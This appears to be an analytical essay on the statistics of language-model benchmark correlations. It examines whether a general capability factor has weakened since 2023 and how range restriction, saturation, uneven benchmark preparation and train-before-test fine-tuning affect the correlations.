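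Negative correlations between residuals are not necessarily a sign of such trade-offs, because subtracting the first component can itself produce them. Krakauer subtracted it from scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialized groups beneath the general factor. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's residuals had to add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities with a fixed sum correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the developers did. Individual correlations may still be informative, such as the −0.80 between GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, although they come from only 19 models.

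When developers with more capable models also prepare more, r is 0.70. The two benchmarks correlate more strongly than they would if preparation were unrelated to ability, because the same models benefit on both. The table assumes that preparation for one benchmark is uncorrelated with preparation for the other. If the two are correlated only because both increase with ability, their correlation c is 0.3² = 0.09 and r is 0.73.

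If preparation raises every model's score by the same amount, the variances and covariances don't change, and neither does the correlation. Researchers try to create this condition with train-before-test, in which they give every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's task. But the same training may not help every model equally. If weaker models gain more, so that training halves every score gap due to ability, the variance from ability falls to 0.25 and r falls to 0.56, as in the last row of the table.

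### Similar models and saturated tests

The last row is a case of range restriction. Nobody prepared for anything, but the correlation is slightly lower than under heavy independent preparation.

Perlitz and colleagues measured this effect on real benchmarks by comparing random sets of models with sets of the same size made up of models ranked next to each other. Benchmark rankings agreed less for the closely ranked models, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. They also found that the top three models are almost never the same across benchmarks.

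Sha and Zhao found a less regular pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted its 4,576 models by overall score and used the participation ratio to estimate the effective number of dimensions in successive groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 at the top. They suggest that the best models are more varied because their developers had different priorities, such as reasoning, instruction-following or knowledge.

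That may be right, but a narrower range of ability at the top would have a similar effect. Sha and Zhao rescaled the benchmarks to equal variance within each group to remove ceiling effects, but rescaling cannot restore the original ratio of ability to noise. Sorting models by overall score also creates disagreement among the benchmarks, because if two models have the same total, one that is ahead on some tests must be behind on others.

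Range restriction alone can't account for the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR in Sha and Zhao's subset of 188 models, because r approaches zero as G shrinks but never becomes negative. Differences in model size don't explain it either. Controlling for parameter count changed the correlation only from −0.635 to −0.625, and among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters it was −0.68. Training trade-offs could produce this result, but so could the selection of models, since well-known ones are overrepresented in the subset.

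Saturation can weaken a correlation even when the models differ greatly in ability. In the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, a small difference in ability changes the expected score q by an amount proportional to q(1 − q). The variance due to ability is therefore proportional to [q(1 − q)]², while the variance due to noise from a limited number of questions is proportional to q(1 − q). As the average score rises from 50% to 95%, q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. If ability contributes five times as much variance as noise at 50%, as in the first row of the table, it contributes slightly less than noise at 95%. The benchmark's correlation with an unsaturated one then falls from 0.83 to about 0.64, and two benchmarks both at 95% correlate at about 0.49.

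Within a single benchmark, saturation can have the opposite effect, making the tasks look more alike. SWE-bench Verified tests whether coding agents can fix real software bugs. Sha and Zhao found that the effective number of dimensions among its 500 tasks fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. When they kept only the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%, the trend disappeared. This check is stronger than rescaling because it uses only tasks that distinguished among the late agents about as well as among the early ones.

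A fall in correlation therefore does not prove that developers targeted particular benchmarks. In the worked cases, preparation lowers r to 0.59 and a narrower range of ability lowers it to 0.56, so the correlation alone can't distinguish between the two causes. A stable correlation doesn't rule out targeting either, because heavy but broad preparation leaves r at 0.82.

Broad preparation changes what the first component measures. We can split p into a breadth term b, which raises a model's scores on all the benchmarks, and a part specific to each benchmark. In the broad case b has a variance of 0.4, so the dimension common to the benchmarks becomes g + b, and 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of its variance is breadth of preparation. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly objects that Epoch AI's index measures a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks"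 rather than capability itself. Two models with the same index score could then perform quite differently on a task that neither developer had prepared for.

### Deep and contingent general capability

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the work of improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers still work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things.

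Training on a single task has produced both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of loosely selected web text, yet they outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks.

The score decomposition shows why benchmark scores can look the same in both worlds. In the deep world, let the variance of ability be 1 and that of preparation be 0. In the contingent world, let the variance of ability be 0 and that of breadth of preparation be 1, because some developers have the resources to work on everything and others do not. With a noise variance of 0.2, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.83 in both worlds. The first components are therefore also identical, and no factor analysis of these scores could distinguish the two worlds.

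Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialized training data. But that spending would also make sense if training on one kind of task improved performance on many others.

Epoch AI suggests separating the explanations by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. With the figures above, a benchmark that nobody had prepared for would correlate with the others at 0.83 in the deep world and at 0 in the contingent one. If ability and breadth each had a variance of 0.5 and were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.55. Choosing the benchmark is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were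 trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for those models. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice towards tests that break the pattern.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model on one kind of task and seeing which other scores rise, with the developer and the model's size held constant. The deep view predicts gains on all tasks, while the contingent view predicts gains only on the tasks used in training. Yang and colleagues ran this experiment with 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on each subject's test.

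| Training subject | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The mathematics column fits the deep view, while the logic and puzzle columns are much closer to the contingent view. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training data contained a lot of mathematics but less logic and fewer puzzles, so further training of any kind brought out mathematical skills the model already had. If so, how deep general capability appears to be depends on the original training data.

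The science column is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The untrained model scored about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it was probably failing to give answers in a usable form. Mathematics training raised the score to 19.6% and logic training to 21.5%, both below chance. Much of these gains may have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

Larger models have shown broader transfer, at least within coding. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. Four of these benchmarks came out after the team had collected its training data. Before the training, the model had often been close to success. On one benchmark,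 its median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish its work by covering every requirement, leaving existing features intact and checking the result, rather than learning new facts about programming.

The three work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, and they tested only coding. Their result shows that gains from training can spread across a family of benchmarks, but not that they reach all benchmarks. Such training would raise correlations among coding tests and, if only some developers did it, lower the correlations between coding and other subjects. They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 20.5% to 26.3%. That gain spread from one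 family of tasks to another, though both involve long sequences of actions with tools.

Transfer also differs between models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models with strong mathematics scores and found that the gains carried over to other kinds of task in some models but not in others. The training method may be part of the reason. Mehta and colleagues review research in which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems transferred better than training a model to imitate worked answers to the same problems (supervised fine-tuning). The current evidence suggests that gains transfer in some cases and not in others, depending on the subject, the model and the method.

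### Practice effects in human tests

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because people usually score higher when they retake a test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, a meta-analysis, lists three possible causes: a real increase in ability, less interference from irrelevant factors such as unfamiliarity with the procedure, and skills that help only on that test. The first corresponds to g in the score decomposition and the third to p. The second has no exact counterpart, but the interference resembles an untrained model's formatting failures.

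Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, asked which of these parts practice improves. They combined 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 participants each took a battery of intelligence tests twice. Across the tests in each battery, they correlated loading on the general factor with average gain on the second attempt. After they corrected for sampling error and imperfect measurement, the correlation was −1.00, meaning that people gained less from repeating tests that depended more on general ability.

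They also examined a South African study that trained people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns. The correlation between the gain on a question and its loading on the general factor was −0.39, and people of lower general ability gained more. This correlation is less secure than the result for whole tests. Wicherts argues in *This (method) is (not) fine* that correlating loadings with gains is a flawed method when applied to single questions, and that statistical corrections cannot fix it. His criticism does not directly affect the analysis of whole tests.

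Even the −1.00 figure shows only where the gains were largest. A small improvement in general ability, combined with larger improvements on the tests that depend on it least, could produce the same figure. Average gains also don't show what happened to the correlations between tests, because a gain that is the same for everyone leaves them unchanged.

Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) checked the correlations directly in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*. They gave 255 students the same 24 tests twice, two weeks apart, and the same factor structure fitted both attempts. They point out that practice need not change the correlations as long as people keep their relative order. All the students had the same practice, so this is close to the equal-preparation case in the first table.

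Developers, by contrast, each decide how much to prepare and for which benchmarks, and correlations change because those decisions differ. Their preparation can also be far more intensive than a second sitting. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that people gain an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate version, and that gains level off after several attempts. Training on 5,000 logic problems raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model from 21% to 98% on the logic test. A few hours of practice also hardly alter the abilities a person brings to a test, whereas all of a model's abilities come from training. The same 5,000 problems added 24 points in mathematics, so the finding that people's practice gains stay close to the practised test cannot be assumed to hold for models.

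## Have the correlations fallen since 2023?

Krakauer has made the most direct attempt to answer this question and concludes that the correlations have fallen. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But these groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and groups that small can differ this much by chance. The fall could also come from a narrower range of ability among the later models or from scores near the ceiling.

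### The rise and the fall

The models in the study came out between February 2019 and December 2025, and Krakauer took most of the scores from developers' own technical reports and model cards. He counts 246 filled cells out of 546, which is 45%, not the 42% he states. Only 22 models have scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. He divided them into periods by the leading method of the time. The last column of the table is not from his paper and is explained below.

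| Period | Models | Mean r | First-component share | 95% interval for one correlation of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | cannot be calculated |
| Frontier-scale models, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Competition among many labs, April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | −0.05 to 0.96 |
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | −0.91 to 0.98 |

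With GPQA Diamond added, only the middle two periods have enough models with scores on all five benchmarks, seven in each. Between those periods, the share falls from 92% to 77%, and the participation ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.62.

A second analysis of the same four benchmarks shows almost no fall. Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share at each step. The share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He argues that the early models, which remain in the pool, hide the later decline.

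Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates correlations. In its summary of the same analysis, it adds that this helps explain the high correlations on some benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath. The stable pooled correlation therefore doesn't rule out a recent fall.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release dates by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing the residuals. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After he removed it, the five-benchmark share for all 19 complete models fell from 90% to 77%, and the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 93% to 81%. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, so the general factor doesn't just reflect models improving over time.

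The detrended 77% matches the five-benchmark figure for April to September 2024. Krakauer concludes that both measure the field's current coherence without the shared trend. But the detrended figure uses all 19 models, including the seven from the period when the share was supposedly 92%, so it can't describe the field's current state. With so few models, the match could easily be a coincidence.

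### How much chance could explain

A standard way to put an interval around a correlation is the statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

where n is the number of models. For r = 0.90 and eight models, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.98. For r = 0.73 and seven models, z is 0.93, the standard error is 0.50 and the interval is −0.05 to 0.96. The second interval covers nearly all of the first.

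Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The two z values differ by 0.54, with a standard error of 0.67. A gap at least that large would arise about 42% of the time if the true correlations were equal.

Krakauer's figures are averages of six correlations, so they are steadier than any single correlation. But all six come from the same few models, which limits the gain in precision. If the six were completely independent, the most favourable case, the gap would be about two standard errors, just enough to pass the usual significance test. The real evidence is weaker than that, and probably much closer to what a single correlation would provide.

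The first and last periods add almost no evidence because they include so few models. The formula divides by zero with three models, and with four, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with almost any true value.

Parallel analysis supported a general factor in all seven combinations of models and benchmarks that Krakauer tested, but gave no sign of a second factor in any of them. For April to September 2024, the second eigenvalue on four benchmarks was 0.42, below the 95th percentile of 1.51 for shuffled data.

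The test could not be run on the last period, because four models are too few for four benchmarks. The paper's suggestion that a second factor appeared in late 2024 therefore relies on the Kaiser criterion and a reported second eigenvalue of 1.88. That value is impossible, because the four eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first accounts for 64% of the total, or 2.56, leaving at most 1.44 for the second. The eigenvalues in the paper's table seem to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and correcting for this gives 1.41. The same correction lowers the first period's second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, below the Kaiser threshold of 1.

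Even the 64% share could be due to chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the 95th percentile for the first component was also 2.56 out of 4, or 64%. Chance would allow an even larger share with four models. The data from the last period therefore can't show whether the general factor weakened, or even whether there was one.

Three other results in the paper seem to support a structural change, but each has a problem:

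- A test for a break in the pooled series gave p = 0.004, with the break in early 2024. Each value in that series shares all but one of its models with the previous value, so the series drifts smoothly, and almost any drift looks significant next to shuffled values. Krakauer acknowledges the overlap.
- He reports that the five-benchmark participation ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models joined the pool. But a first-component share of 90% limits the ratio to 1/0.9², or 1.23, which is the figure he gives elsewhere for the same 19 models.
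- What he calls the "great rotation" is a 6.4-degree change in the first component's weights when one model, DeepSeek V3, joined the pool. The old and new sets of weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and removing GPT-4 from the full set turns them by 3.4 degrees.

### Shorter windows and lower ceilings

Krakauer argues that dates can't explain the fall in correlations between the two middle periods because each covers only a few months. But the first lasted 13 months and the second six. He estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 points a year, which is 37 points over the first period and 17 over the second. The first period also included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores.

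The later models may therefore have been closer together in ability, which would lower the correlations through range restriction. For r to fall from 0.90 to 0.73 with everything else unchanged, the standard deviation of general ability would have to shrink by 45%. A reduction that large is plausible because the window is less than half as long, although differences between large and small models released at the same time would partly offset the narrowing.

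Ceiling effects are the other likely cause. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. If GPQA Diamond averaged about 55% in the later period, the other four averaged about 86%. The curve that Krakauer fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%, so models at 86% had little room left to improve.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.90, and the rest of the variance is noise from the limited number of questions. If the average score on GSM8K and MMLU rises from 70% to 93% while the other two averages stay the same, the S-shaped curve implies that the ratio of ability to noise on those two tests falls from 9 to about 2.8. They would then correlate at 0.74 with each other and 0.81 with the other two. The mean correlation would drop to 0.82, which accounts for about half of the reported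 fall. If HumanEval also reached 93%, the mean would drop to 0.78, which accounts for most of the fall.

A ceiling changes the correlations less if the tests differ mostly in the narrower skills they measure, rather than because of noise, since it compresses differences in those skills along with differences in general ability. But noise was probably considerable on some of these tests. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is large compared with the gaps between leading models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* also cites a review that judged 2% of the questions in MMLU's mathematics section and 42% of those in GSM8K invalid. If many of the remaining errors are on faulty questions, the last few points are a poor measure of a model's ability in arithmetic.

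Krakauer could have checked for some of this by repeating the analysis with ranks or logit scores. In Zhu's data, changing the scale raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% with raw scores to 91.8% with logit scores and 94.5% with ranks. Those increases are larger than the fall between Krakauer's two middle periods.

### Specialization or preparation?

Krakauer thinks the general factor weakened because developers stopped using the same approach. In 2023 they were all training larger models on more data. Later they tried mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, along with long chains of reasoning, outside tools and extra training on code.

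His evidence for specialization is the pattern of correlations that remained after he removed the first component. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond at +0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at +0.53. He calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution." These positive correlations are more informative than the negative ones, because removing the first component pushes the remaining correlations below zero on average.

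The pairs also differ in difficulty, however. MATH and GPQA Diamond were the hard tests in this set, while GSM8K and HumanEval were the easy ones. If a single ability determined all the scores, strong models' scores would level off on the easy tests while still rising on the hard ones, and a straight-line component can't fit both patterns. Its errors would be similar for tests of similar difficulty, which would produce the same two pairs without any specialization.

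The changes in these pairs' correlations over time are also hard to interpret. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13 between the two middle periods, which Krakauer reads as the reasoning cluster breaking up. The correlation between GSM8K and HumanEval changed much less, from +0.41 to +0.32. Each figure comes from seven models. The drop for MATH and GPQA Diamond is about 1.8 standard errors after allowing for the component already removed, and this pair is one of ten in which a large change might have appeared.

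The timing also fits his explanation poorly. Reasoning models such as o1-preview arrived in September 2024 and belong to the last period, so they can't have caused the fall from 92% to 80% before then. Tools can't have affected the scores directly either, since Krakauer says the benchmarks were designed to test models without them.

Uneven preparation for specific benchmarks would also lower the correlations and could make the residuals cluster, regardless of how the models are designed. The matrix lists each model's name, developer and release date, and the parameter count for 13 of them, but it doesn't include information about training data. Some of the changes on Krakauer's list, such as extra training on code, may be partly benchmark preparation.

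### Evidence from 2026

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared successive groups of frontier models on the same benchmarks over periods of equal length. Several studies give more recent estimates of the general factor, but each covers a single set of models.

Zhu's July 2026 snapshot comes closest in quality because its test conditions were uniform. Its first-component share of 79% is lower than Krakauer's peak, but the tests and models differ, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of common variance by 14.9 percentage points in the main analysis, and by 24.1 points when the data had one row per base model. Zhu recommends comparing models from a single release window when choosing between current models.

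*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested agents on 54 benchmarks. For eight models using the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs each task), the first component captured 73.7% of the variance. Chance could produce only about 24% in a table of this shape, but the models covered several levels of capability, which raises the figure. When the analysis included runs with other harnesses, the share fell to 67.1%. A study that changed harness between two periods could therefore report a fall of several points caused only by that change.

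The choice of complete rows can matter even more. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* calculated the first-component share for four blocks of one public matrix, each with no missing scores. The share was 90% for 42 models on four benchmarks, 78% for 11 models on seven, 87% for seven models on ten, and 90% for six models on 13. The blocks mix models from different dates and are not a time series, but their shares vary as much as those in Krakauer's middle periods.

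One published table allows a rough comparison over time, though for only two benchmarks. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 models released up to March 2026 and found a correlation of 0.72. Amin did not compare periods, but about half of the models date from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 or later. The table below shows the results of splitting Amin's scores at that point.

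| Models | Number | Standard deviation, SWE-bench Verified | Standard deviation, GPQA Diamond | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-5 | 16 | 15.0 points | 12.9 points | 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 and later | 18 | 2.3 points | 6.3 points | 0.44 | −0.03 to 0.75 |
| All | 34 | 17.1 points | 12.1 points | 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The pooled correlation is well above the correlation in either half, as Epoch AI's warning predicts. The later models are better at both tasks, so combining the halves raises the correlation.

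The later correlation is lower than the earlier one, but by less than half a standard error. The difference also depends heavily on which models are included. Without Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified but only 74.1% on GPQA Diamond, the later correlation rises to 0.64, above the earlier one. If that model is kept and the five that Amin added from April 2026 are included, it is 0.51. Some weakening would be expected anyway because scores on SWE-bench Verified had bunched closely together, with the five best coding models in the March panel spanning only 0.9 points.

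These scores are mostly self-reported, so they can't settle the question, but they show no sign of the sharp fall that Krakauer's last period suggests. Amin predicts that the correlation will stay above 0.5 until May 2027 on any panel of more than 30 frontier models. On a panel covering two years of releases, the correlation could stay above 0.5 solely because of the range of release dates, even if the correlation among current models had fallen.

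### A test that could detect a fall

A better test would start with about a dozen benchmarks on which even the best models have plenty of room to improve. One operator would run every model, old and new, with the same harness and settings. Zhu notes that leaderboards can't supply an older and a newer model tested at the same time under the same conditions. The operator would also have to hold reasoning effort constant. In Amin's table, GPT-5.4 scores 84.2% on GPQA Diamond at its standard setting and 92.0% at its highest, a gap larger than the standard deviation among all the models from GPT-5 onwards.

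The time windows should be equally long, perhaps six months each, and the models in each should vary equally in ability. Researchers could match the spread in ability using a separate set of tests, because selecting models by their total scores on the same benchmarks would lower the correlations between those benchmarks.

The test would need far more models than Krakauer had. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 in a single correlation requires about 57 models in each window, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 requires about 300. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of pairs, since every pair uses the same models. Variants of one base model should count as one model. Zhu's snapshot had only 89 distinct base models with complete scores, so an adequate sample would probably have to include many open-weight models as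 well as the leading commercial ones.

Researchers should choose the statistic before seeing the scores and report it for raw scores, logit scores and ranks. They could then shuffle the models between the two windows thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data show a fall at least as large as the real one. This test avoids the problem with Krakauer's pooled series because no model belongs to both windows.

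To distinguish preparation from other causes, the suite should include both benchmarks that developers advertise and new ones they have never seen. If the models differed less in ability, correlations would fall among both kinds. If developers had prepared unevenly for the advertised benchmarks, correlations involving those benchmarks would fall, while correlations among the unseen ones would change little.

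## What happens when every model gets the same preparation

Comparisons over time have not separated preparation from the other explanations. Researchers can't remove preparation from a finished model, but they can train every model further on the test's task. If uneven preparation had lowered the correlations between benchmarks, this training should raise them. Moritz Hardt and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems ran this experiment on open-weight models, and the correlations rose substantially. It is less clear how much of the rise came from evening out the developers' preparation.

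### The advantage of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, introduced the term "training on the test task" and measured the effect of the practice, which they don't regard as cheating. Their examples include adding instruction data to a model's first training stage (Qwen), rewriting training text as questions and answers (StableLM 2), and choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores (Gemma and Llama 3).

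Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The team therefore divided 56 base models (models without instruction tuning) into those trained before and after November 2023. For MMLU and GSM8K, they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is then the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

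The team next fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. The older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones, and many that had scored around chance improved by ten points or more.

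Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the team fine-tuned only some of the older models, which produced a gap like the one between old and new models. A further round of fine-tuning for all the older models removed it. The second used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Newer models showed no clear advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer's text, but they did when the team rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, like MMLU's. Practice with multiple choice would explain that difference, but memorized questions (contamination) would not.

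The newer models' advantage could still have been partly real. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format, so the older models may have acquired a skill that the newer ones already had. In either case, developers had raised particular scores by very different amounts, and such uneven boosts lower correlations in the score decomposition. But the study mainly compared averages on two benchmarks rather than correlations across many.

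### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured those correlations using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples, and the set covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

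The team first tested every model as released, with no examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, which produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. For a given benchmark, every model made five passes through the same training examples, up to 50,000 of them. The team used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and tried three learning rates. They used separate validation questions to choose the best version before running the final test.

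| Measure | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall's τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Same, counting insignificant score differences as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Mean τ, ten benchmarks with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| First-component share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second-component share, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First-component share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

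At a mean τ of 0.52, two benchmarks rank an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.76, the figure is 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. In one, its agreement with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

The second and third rows rule out a shortage of test questions as the main cause of the disagreement. If it were the main cause, counting small differences as ties or keeping only the large benchmarks would have removed much of the disagreement before any fine-tuning.

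NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, changed the most. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 50th of the 61 models on it, behind a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Afterwards the Qwen model ranked 14th and the GPT-2 model 55th. Qwen1.5-14B is very unlikely to have known fewer facts than GPT-2, so its first score must mostly have reflected how it answered.

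Benchmarks on the same subject also agreed better. Agreement between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84, while agreement between mathematics and medicine rose from 0.59 to 0.77. Before the fine-tuning, a buyer choosing a model for mathematics would have made quite different choices depending on which mathematics test they used.

### What the rise in agreement implies

The formula for equal correlations roughly estimates how much benchmark-specific variation the fine-tuning removed. With 24 benchmarks, a first-component share of 70% corresponds to a typical correlation between benchmarks of about 0.69, and a share of 86% to about 0.85. If general ability has a variance of 1, the variance specific to each benchmark falls from 0.46 to 0.17, a drop of more than 60%.

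Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates model potential, their term for what a model can achieve after adaptation. They suggest that the smaller components in direct evaluation may reflect differences in exposure to particular tasks. Giving every model the same training would even out that exposure and shrink those components.

If fine-tuning also made the models more alike in ability, the resulting range restriction would lower the correlations, so it can't explain the rise. Two other objections are more serious. Fine-tuning may have corrected failures that had nothing to do with developers' choices, and it may have introduced a common factor of its own.

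The Pythia models provide a check on the first objection. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their developers could not have prepared one for a benchmark more than another. Yet the models had some of the lowest agreement in direct evaluation and the highest after fine-tuning.

| Family | Mean τ, direct | Mean τ, train-before-test | First-component share, direct | First-component share, train-before-test |
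|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |

Uneven preparation can't explain Pythia's rise from 0.25 to 0.88. More likely, models with little experience of these tasks scored near chance on many benchmarks, and near chance, luck and answer format largely decide the ranking. Fine-tuning raised their scores above chance, and the larger models then did better on almost every benchmark.

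When Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models, mean agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the rise from fine-tuning. They regard the examples as a weaker form of task preparation, which is reasonable because five examples can show a model what kind of answer to give but can hardly teach it medicine. However, the rise in agreement does not show that developers had optimized some of the models for the benchmark.

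A model's score after fine-tuning depends partly on how well it learns from new examples. If some models learn better than others on every task, fine-tuning could make model rankings similar across benchmarks even if they weren't before.

Zhang and colleagues checked this using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. They collected text from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and the research archive arXiv, all written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the common order existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning revealed it.

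For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. But this means the check is weakest for instruction-tuned models, which are nearly all the models people use. Even the 0.78 could come largely from size, since bigger models tend to be better both at predicting text and at learning from examples. Repeating the check among models of similar size would help show how much of the agreement comes from size.

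### How much of the common factor is size?

Model size matters a great deal in this sample. Pretraining computation varies more than 5,000-fold among the models with published training details, and the first component after fine-tuning rises with it. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower.

| Parameters | Mean τ, direct | Mean τ, train-before-test |
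|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal preparation raised agreement in every group, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on mixing small and large models. But among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs differently after fine-tuning. The groups are small, some with only five models, so the individual figures are uncertain. Yi, whose models all had 6 or 9 billion parameters and similar amounts of pretraining computation, shows the same pattern.

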